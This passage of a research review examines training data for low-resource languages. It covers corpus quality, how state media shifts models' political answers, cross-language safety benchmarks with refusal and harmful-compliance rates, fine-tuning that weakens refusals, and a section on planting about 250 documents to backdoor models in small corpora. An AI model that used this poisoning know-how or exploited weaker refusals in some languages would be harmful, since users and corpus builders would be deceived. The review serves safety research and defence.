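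Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues (2023), in *Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages*, built WURA, a corpus of sixteen African languages and four widely spoken ones, by cleaning Google's mC4 corpus and crawling African news sites. The model they trained on it was more than twice as effective as Google's multilingual T5 at answering questions across languages, which they credit to the quality of the data. Some of the gain probably comes from training on only twenty languages, since multilingual T5 was trained on more than 100. Lombard and colleagues later ran both corpora through the same automatic filters, which kept 88% of WURA's words and 82% of mC4's. The difference is modest, although such filters miss many faults that a speaker would notice.

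### What the subject matter adds

Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Lugha-Llama*, ran a more closely matched experiment in Swahili. They trained four copies of Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on a billion tokens each. The data came from WURA's Swahili text and from a collection of English web pages that language models had rated as educational. The team used the web pages both in English and in a Swahili translation by GPT-4o. They tested the models on exam questions translated from English.

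| Training text | Swahili questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| WURA only | 41.0% |
| 60% WURA, 40% educational pages in English | 42.6% |
| 60% WURA, 40% educational pages translated into Swahili | 46.0% |
| Translated educational pages only | 43.8% |

Machine-translated text raised the score more than the same amount of curated Swahili web text did. Buzaaba and colleagues conclude that the content of the educational pages matters more than their language. The test favors that conclusion because both the exam and the pages came from English. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that many questions look alike in every language because they contain symbols and names.

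The gaps are also small. On a 500-question test, the difference between 41.0% and 46.0% is 25 correct answers, and each score has a margin of error of about four points either way. A gap of 1.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance. The four copies weren't perfectly matched either, because the translation came to only 190 million tokens and the last copy was trained on it about five times.

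A different test reversed part of the ranking. In longer runs of 10 billion tokens across all of WURA's languages, Buzaaba and colleagues replaced 40% of the text with English educational pages. The average score on African exam questions rose from 33.2 to 34.3, but the score on AfriQA, which tests question answering across languages, fell from 34.2 to 30.3. English pages about mathematics raised the AfriQA score to 37.7.

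*AfriqueLLM* extends this work to 20 African languages and varies the mix of data more systematically. The table gives scores out of 100 for Google's Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters.

| Text added in training | Translation | Maths | Exam questions | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Web text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Web text, code, maths, parallel data | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
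| Web text, code, maths, machine translations | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

Almost all of the improvement in translation came from ordinary web text, which slightly lowered the scores for maths and exam questions. About two billion tokens of code and maths, with 324 million tokens of machine-translated pages and maths problems, then raised the maths score by seven points. Each kind of text mostly improved the skills related to it. The sets differ in size by about a tenth, which is unlikely to explain such a large change in maths alone.

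In the team's results, the starting model seems to matter at least as much as the data mix, which the team calls the strongest determinant of the gains. With the same mix, the average score rose by 4.0 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and by 25.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

Having some text in a language mattered more than what the text was about. A Qwen model trained on 20 languages, with extra code and maths, averaged 32.0 on five other languages, including Ewe, Twi and Wolof. That was no better than before the training. Adding text in 30 more languages, including those five, raised the average to 48.6.

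### What narrow sources leave out

Corpora for many African languages lean heavily towards religious text, as the Bible's share of FineWeb2 illustrates. Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025), in *AfroXLMR-Social*, tested whether adding everyday language makes up for this. They further trained AfroXLMR, an existing model for African languages, on 3.56 million sentences from news sites and X, the social network, in 14 languages. They then compared how well the model classified posts by sentiment, emotion and hate speech before and after this training, using posts that people had labelled for earlier projects.

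The average F1 score rose from 51.4 to 58.2 for sentiment, from 44.3 to 51.5 for emotion, and from 65.2 to 69.8 for hate speech. Some individual scores rose much more, including sentiment in Swahili, from 28.3 to 61.4, and emotion in Igbo, from 26.3 to 54.5. Belay and colleagues report gains in every language and task, but their figures include small drops for hate speech in Hausa, Somali and Swahili.

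The experiment lacks a copy of the model trained on the same amount of extra religious text, so it can't separate the effect of the new text's style from the effect of extra training. One result points to style, because the sentiment score for Algerian Arabic rose by 12 points even though the new text included none, though the Moroccan Arabic in the mix may have helped. The amount of new text doesn't explain the gains by itself either, since Hausa had slightly more sentences from X than any other language but some of the smallest gains.

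A religious corpus also lacks ordinary and technical words. The Masakhane translation models that did badly on a Covid-19 questionnaire had learned mostly from religious magazines, and *AfriqueLLM* measured the effect of missing technical text on maths scores. Tests built from single words can hide the shortage because they leave out many of the terms that scripture is least likely to contain. Alabi and colleagues dropped 79 of the 353 word pairs from their Twi test because a word in each pair needs a longer phrase in Twi. In Yoruba, the words that needed a phrase were mostly from science and technology, such as "laboratory", which becomes "research room".

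The effect of dialect is harder to isolate. The Twi Bible is mostly in the Asante dialect and the Jehovah's Witnesses text mostly in Akuapem, and the two spell many word endings differently. When Alabi and colleagues added the Jehovah's Witnesses text, the character-based method's score fell from 0.44 to 0.38. They blame the mixture of dialects, but the added text also had many misspellings. Te Hiku Media's speech model is a clearer case, because its engineers could identify the northern "wh" as the sound the model had lost. For written Twi, a lab could make a test in each dialect and see which score drops as the mix changes.

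A multiple-choice test can entirely miss translated phrasing. Alabi and colleagues noticed that parts of the Twi Wikipedia read as if second-language speakers had written them. The Swahili copy with the highest exam score was trained on GPT-4o's translations, and it might write stilted Swahili that the exam doesn't detect. To measure this, Swahili speakers would have to read passages from each copy, without knowing which was which, and choose the more natural one.

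### State media and political answers

The source of the text can also change the opinions in a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) by continuing the training of copies of Meta's Llama 2 on up to 64,000 Chinese documents each. One copy was trained on news that the government had scripted, another on other news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, and a third on a sample of ordinary Chinese web pages. The team then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's.

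All three sets made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news described China as a democracy.

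Chinese is not a low-resource language, but Llama 2 had been trained on very little of it, so the experiment resembles adding a small language to a mostly English model. However, the copies were trained on the news last. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that later text probably has more influence, so the effect in ordinary pretraining may be smaller.

One research team couldn't retrain commercial models, so it compared their answers to the same questions in two languages. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable than its English ones 75.3% of the time for questions about China, compared with 52.8% for questions about other subjects. The team then tested four commercial models in the languages of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the language's speakers. Where the press was less free, answers in the country's own language tended to favour its government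 more than answers in English did. Solomon Messing, a co-author, has since rerun the tests on current models and reports a correlation of −0.89 between this tendency and press freedom across 38 countries.

In several low-resource languages, state media makes up a large part of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) matched FineWeb2's pages against a list of state and public broadcasters that rates each outlet as government-controlled or editorially independent.

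| Language | State and public media's share of FineWeb2 pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |

A controlled outlet may belong to a government other than the one that rules the speakers. The ratings date from 2025, when the list reclassified the American broadcasters Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled. Part of the Uyghur figure could therefore be American reporting critical of Beijing. The shares may also be too low, because Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites. Waight and colleagues found that just 12% of the web pages that shared long passages with Chinese state-coordinated text came from a known government or news site.

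Li and colleagues tested four older models that look up documents before they answer. They asked which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, and scored the answers by their agreement with Wikipedia. Consulting state media lowered agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in two. Consulting Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8, partly because Wikipedia was also the answer key. Answers to the same question in different languages diverged most when the model read the English-language state media that countries aim at foreigners.

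Differences between languages can have causes other than the source of the data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* explains that the region a model comes from affects its training data, the languages it supports and the rules on what it may say, and that outsiders can't easily separate these influences. *Clash of Languages* (2026) offers some evidence that developers' choices are not the main cause. Across 11 models, 16 languages and 14 political topics, it finds that the language of the question shifted answers about three times as much as the choice of model. The models shared this pattern, which would be unlikely if each company's own rules had produced it. But no language leaned one way on every topic, so developers can't fix the problem with a single correction for each language.

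Researchers disagree on how general the effect is. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports differences between English, Spanish and French large enough to change comparisons between models, and cites another 2026 study that found very few. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine change with the language, but it does not trace the change to particular training texts.

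The Chinese experiment is therefore the main causal evidence, and a lab could repeat it for Uyghur. Li and colleagues kept only languages with more than 100,000 pages, so Uyghur has at least 17,800 pages from state and public media, compared with the 6,400 documents that shifted Llama 2. The lab could train one copy of a model on all the Uyghur text and another on the same amount of text without those pages, then have Uyghur speakers judge the answers. The effect might be weaker than in the Chinese experiment because the state media would be mixed with other text during training.

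*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose builders screened their Russian data for state propaganda, topic by topic. They argue that Russian law has suppressed other views on these topics, so the remaining text doesn't reflect what Russian speakers think. Training the model with and without the filter would show how much the filter changes the model's answers and whether it also removes harmless Russian text.

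### Whether consent makes a better model

The evidence that domain matters is fairly strong, since adding maths, educational pages or social media posts improved the corresponding skills in several experiments. The evidence on quality is more mixed. Clean text clearly helped in Twi, but models trained on the three large Basque corpora described earlier had almost the same scores, even though the corpora differed a lot in quality.

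Consent doesn't itself affect a model's output, because two copies trained on identical text would be the same even if the writers had agreed to only one of the uses. Alabi and colleagues, Buzaaba and colleagues, and *AfriqueLLM* all varied how clean the text was or what it was about, not whether its writers had consented. The best Yoruba embeddings in the 2019 study depended on JW300, whose publisher later refused Masakhane permission to use it.

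Asking for consent can change a model indirectly by changing which text the developer gets. Speakers who agree to take part may also correct mistakes or say which dialect they speak. Te Hiku's repair of its speech model is evidence that people who know a language well curate its data well, but it doesn't show that permission itself improved the model.

When publishers refuse to let crawlers collect their text, the remaining text can be worse. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state and public media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the most recent jump, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent publishers blocking crawlers. FineWeb2's data ends before then, so its figures for Hausa would miss any similar change. A developer who respects such blocks could pay the publishers for a licence or limit how much text comes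 from controlled outlets.

Two experiments could separate the effect of consent from the effect of who collects the data. In a language with 200 websites, a lab could ask every owner for permission, then train one model on the sites that agreed and another on an equal amount of text drawn from all 200. Any difference between the models would show the effect of the refusals. The lab could also give equal budgets to a team led by speakers and an outside contractor to collect text, requiring both to get consent from every contributor. If the speakers' text produced the better model, the likely reason would be their knowledge of the language, since all contributors to both datasets had consented.

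## Measuring how the source of the data affects safety

Researchers have rarely trained copies of a model on text from different sources and then compared how safe the copies are. Most of the evidence comes from comparing one model across languages, so people have to infer how much of the difference comes from the data.

The usual measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A tester writes the requests, translates them into each language, collects the answers and has another model label them. Early studies, mostly of models from 2023, found that models refused much less often in low-resource languages than in English.

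### Nonsense that looks safe

A garbled answer isn't harmful, so a model that performs poorly in a language can get a low harmful compliance rate. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately counts harmful answers, refusals, and off-target answers in which the model seems to have misunderstood. The table converts its averages across 16 models into answers per 1,000 harmful requests.

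| Answer | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 158 | 172 |
| Refusal | 781 | 627 |
| Off-target | 61 | 201 |

The harmful compliance rate is 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages, which looks like almost no difference. But the models refused 154 fewer requests in the African languages and gave 140 more off-target answers. Leaving out the off-target answers gives a different comparison:

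English: 158 / (158 + 781) = 16.8%

African languages: 172 / (172 + 627) = 21.5%

This second calculation assumes that the models would have treated the requests they misunderstood like the ones they understood. If they had refused all the misunderstood requests, the rate for the African languages would stay at 17.2%. If they had complied with all of them, it would be 37.3%. A later model that understands the languages better could have a rate anywhere in that range, so a low rate today doesn't reliably predict the next version's rate.

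Native speakers labelled a smaller sample, 50 requests in each language put to five models:

| Language | Harmful | Refusal | Off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% |

Amharic looks the safest of the six languages if only harmful compliance is counted, but the models refused only 15% of the Amharic requests. The model that Akinode and colleagues used to label answers agreed with the speakers on 80% of the Swahili answers but only 57% of the Amharic ones. Automatic labelling is therefore least reliable in the languages that models misunderstand most.

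Widely spoken languages have the same problem when the model is small. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) audited harmless answers from four small models that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40% were real refusals, while 51.5% either cited a poor command of the language or were unusable.

Adding harmless requests to a safety test helps to show when a low harm score may come from off-target answers rather than safe ones. Akinode and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o went off target on 13% of harmless requests in English and 40% in Yoruba, so a low harm score for Yoruba is weak evidence that the model is safe in that language.

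### When the translation changes the test

A bad translation can make a request harmless or impossible to follow. If a translator turns "poison" into "medicine", the model gives an innocent answer, and a labeller who sees only the English original may still mark it as harmful. Translation errors can therefore push the measured rate of harmful answers up or down.

Nawal and colleagues measured how often ten models went on to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The rate was 27.5 percentage points higher in Igbo than in English. To check how much translation errors matter, they then kept only the requests that other models judged to be faithful translations. The gap fell to 23.3 points, so translation errors seem to explain about 15% of it. No Igbo speaker made those judgements, and a model may miss mistakes that a speaker would catch.

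Even a perfectly translated safety benchmark can miss much of the risk if its subject is foreign to the people who speak the language. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 harmful requests from a public English benchmark, then rewrote them around African places and institutions. With the rewritten requests, GPT-4o's harmful compliance rate rose from 3% to 23% in English and from 15% to 28% on average in seven African languages. The gap between English and the African languages shrank from 12 percentage points to 5. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models on the well-known English requests or ones like them, which would make English look safer than it is.

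### Results for models in 2026

The table gives harmful compliance rates from *TukaBench* for some of the newer models, with off-target answers beside them.

| Model | English, harmful | African languages, harmful | African languages, off-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 44.0% |
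| Qwen 3.5 27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 20.4% |

The strongest commercial models now show little or no gap between English and the African languages in how often they give harmful answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, still gave more than twice as many harmful answers in the African languages as in English.

Small open models do much worse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on safe and unsafe requests in ten African languages and used a strong OpenAI model to score the answers out of 100. On handling safety and risk, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English, and its score for language quality was 8.4 in the African languages, compared with 74.1 in English. A local start-up that can't afford a commercial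 service is likely to build on a model of about that size.

The gaps are even larger for some languages of Asia and Russia, at least in older models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. An automatic labeller produced these figures and may have counted some nonsense as compliance.

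Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found benchmarks for many Asian languages but fewer for African ones. They cite a 2025 survey of nearly 300 publications, which found that safety research in other languages was falling further behind research in English. The regional benchmarks they list are for Africa and Asia, so there is very little evidence on safety in Indigenous languages of the Americas or the Pacific.

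### Harmless fine-tuning data in nine languages

Developers who adapt a model to a new language usually fine-tune it on ordinary questions and answers. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such data weakens refusals. They had a model write 1,000 harmless English examples, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned six small models from three families on each language separately, running each combination three times.

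The test set contained 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed every translation into their language and rewrote any that had the wrong meaning. The table shows harmful compliance rates before and after fine-tuning for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Fine-tuning language | English requests | Requests in the fine-tuning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | – |
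| | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | – |
| | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | – |
| | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
| | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless examples more than doubled Gemma's rate of unsafe responses but lowered Qwen's. Qwen's lower rate in Hindi, 4.8%, probably reflects damage from training rather than a gain in safety, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning.

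Testing only in English can miss the effect of fine-tuning on safety. Fine-tuning the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, on the English examples hardly changed how often it complied with English requests. But the copy that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned in Portuguese complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as it had before fine-tuning.

The results are weaker evidence about truly small languages, because the models officially support all nine languages tested. Irish has the least data, and speakers judged 17% of a sample of its training translations inaccurate, compared with 2% or less for the other languages. The Irish models often behaved differently from the rest, but the bad translations could be the reason. In the two smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose more for languages with more data online, the opposite of what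 one might expect if scarce data made refusals fragile. The main models had at most 4 billion parameters, but a smaller test of models with 8 to 14 billion also found that Llama became less safe and Qwen refused more.

Good provenance doesn't guarantee a safe model. Every example in the study had a known origin and harmless content, yet some of the models became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Developers still need to test the finished model in the language it will serve.

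### Four possible causes

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which a model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages. The paper acknowledges that the test can't show how much of this difference comes from translation errors, labelling errors, scarce pretraining text or cultural framing.

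The most common explanation for weaker safety in low-resource languages is scarce pretraining text. Lemofouet and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which safety training mainly helped languages that pretraining had covered well. *AfriGuard* offers a more direct comparison. Qwen3.5 4B scored 36.0 for safety in the ten African languages, and a version trained further on African-language text scored 50.6. Language quality also rose, from 16.4 to 39.7, so much of the safety improvement probably came from understanding the requests better. In English, however, the safety score fell from 78.0 to 70.0. The adapted version was also trained differently to follow instructions, so the extra text isn't the only difference between the two.

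Scarcity of data doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. In the speakers' labels above, models understood Hausa about as well as Swahili, judging by their off-target answers, but refused 43% of the Hausa requests and 62% of the Swahili ones. Models also gave off-target answers six times as often in Amharic as in Hausa, though the two languages have similar amounts of data. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is the Amharic script, which tokenisers cut into many more pieces than Latin letters. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya 101 understood Yoruba poorly, although its developers deliberately included Yoruba in its training.

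In *LSR* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. The paper attributes this order to the amount of training text. But it used only 14 requests per language, so the difference between Yoruba and Hausa is about two requests. It also assumes that Yoruba has more text than Hausa, while Akinode and colleagues rank Hausa above Yoruba.

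Poorly translated safety data may also make models less safe in low-resource languages. Safety training uses examples to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and developers often translate these examples from English. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. One project processed Hausa and Swahili in the same way, but its translated policy texts scored 93.3 for quality in Swahili and 66.4 in Hausa, which was below the project's own standard. The audit also found two datasets that sounded as if speakers of the language had written them, although their makers had written them in English and machine-translated them.

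Those findings show that some safety data is bad, but not that it made a model less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues describe better evidence for that link from Hindi, where training a model on 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked as well as training it on 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also cite work on a harm filter for Singapore that did worse after training on crude translations. Nobody seems to have run a similar test in a language like Hausa, by training one copy of a model on translated refusals and another on refusals written by speakers.

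Harm filters are separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. In *AfriGuard*, where about half the requests were unsafe, nearly half of the filters scored 53.1 or less out of 100 in the African languages, which is close to guessing. Some mostly missed harm, and others mostly blocked harmless requests. Azime and colleagues then trained a 270-million-parameter filter on their own data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times larger. This suggests that a lack of suitable training data is a large part of the problem, though the test requests came from the same process as the training requests, which gives their filter an advantage.

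A weak filter lets harmful answers reach users, but it can't explain why an open model without a filter complies with harmful requests. A weak filter can also distort the measurement. The figures for Bashkir and Tajik come from WildGuard, a filter that often missed unsafe requests in *AfriGuard*.

Without safety tests written by native speakers, a developer can release an unsafe model without noticing, though the lack of tests doesn't itself make the model less safe. Onuoha and colleagues found no Hausa or Swahili test material on self-harm or sexual content that speakers had written themselves. Marivate attributes the shortage of good evaluation to a shortage of people. Judges need to know the culture well enough to tell whether a chatbot's answers are safe, and being able to read the language isn't enough.

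Of the four causes, scarce text is the best supported explanation for why models misunderstand small languages. The difference between Hausa and Swahili suggests that refusals also depend on safety training, but no experiment has yet separated the effects of these two causes. None of these studies varied where the pretraining text came from, so they can't show whether scripture, news or forum posts make a safer model.

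### Planted pages in a small corpus

Corpus builders who don't know who published a page also can't tell whether someone put it there to influence models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents an attacker would need. About 250 were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In these pretraining runs the backdoor only made models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't establish that 250 pages could undo a model's refusals.

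If the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the corpus, having billions of pages does not make English safe. Small languages have a further problem, because 250 planted pages would make up more than 2.5% of the text in each of the 1,665 FineWeb2 corpora with fewer than 10,000 documents. On a narrow subject such as a vaccine or a local election, those pages could easily outnumber all the others, and a model might then repeat their claims in ordinary answers.

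Automatic filters offer limited protection. The Slovak content farm described earlier, which was probably run for advertising money, passed every filter despite having more than a million pages. An attacker who wrote fluent text on a few hundred pages would be harder to spot.

If a provenance record keeps each page's address and date, a builder can notice that 200 pages on one subject appeared in the same month on new sites, limit how much text comes from any one site, and remove suspect pages from later versions when someone reports them. A small corpus is also easier to check, because two or three speakers could read 500 pages in full, which nobody can do for Slovak.

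### Repeated text and privacy

Developers often compensate for a small corpus by training on it several times, as in the Swahili experiment described earlier. FineWeb2 also repeats its best documents. If a developer made five passes over a corpus containing ten copies of Amina's post, the model would train on the post 50 times.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that a model was more likely to memorise a passage and reproduce it word for word when the training data contained more copies of it, and that larger models memorised more. The study used mainly English text, but there is no obvious reason why the same would not be true of Hausa posts.

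The harm depends on what the passage contains. Amina wanted people to read her remark about the rains. But if a woman asks a health question on a forum and mentions her village and her job, many speakers of a small language could recognise her even without her name. A model might repeat the question years after she deletes it.

Developers can keep writers' names out of the training text by storing them in a separate provenance file. They can also remove phone numbers and addresses, and limit how many times the model trains on personal posts. To check what the finished model has memorized, they can give it the opening words of a sample of pages and count how often it completes them exactly. This test matters more for forum posts than for scripture, which people already quote from memory.

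### Safety data written by speakers

Tattle, an Indian organisation that builds tools against online abuse, has tried writing safety tests with the people who know the harms best. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, followed its work from April to December 2024. ML Commons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, funded Tattle to produce 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and on sex-related crimes, two of the consortium's 12 categories of harm. Hindi has far more text than most languages studied in this field, but it also lacks safety data written by its speakers.

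Tattle invited 23 contributors, including social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists. Many belonged to, or worked closely with, marginalised communities. They met online for six 90-minute workshops and wrote prompts in small groups. Some preferred to talk through real cases, which other contributors and Tattle's staff later turned into prompts. The contributors also argued that one category should cover sexual violence instead of sex-related crimes, an objection that a translator working from a finished English list could not have made.

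Because the material was upsetting, contributors could open the documents only during the workshops, held at most once a week. Tattle also arranged counselling with a mental health provider.

Tattle paid participants 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the going rate in India for such work. It had money left over at the end, so it added 932 rupees for each workshop attended, which brought the total to about $30 a workshop. If all 23 people had attended all six workshops, they would have earned about $4,200 in total, or $2.10 a prompt. Akinode and colleagues paid translators $0.50 a prompt to correct and adapt machine translations. At Tattle's rate, covering all 12 categories would cost about $25,000 a language, before counselling and staff time.

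That is little money for a large AI company, but Tattle's bid still counted as expensive and won only a pilot. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle was unlikely to get funding for a larger dataset made this way. Even with better pay, one past contributor declined to join because they expected more.

Tattle also hasn't settled who should control the data. It must decide whether to charge social media companies for a separate list of more than 650 abusive terms in four Indian languages, which they could use to moderate posts. Most contributors thought that decision was Tattle's to make, and leaned towards giving platforms access if it would help women and minorities even slightly. One wanted stricter licence terms and more independence from technology companies. Collective decisions are hard to organise when contributors come and go, and when some face physical violence that worries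 them more than online abuse.

The study describes how Tattle worked but doesn't measure whether the prompts caught more failures than translated ones would have. The lead author helped run the project. A fair test would give several models the 2,000 prompts and 2,000 translated ones on the same subjects, and have Hindi speakers who wrote neither set label the answers.
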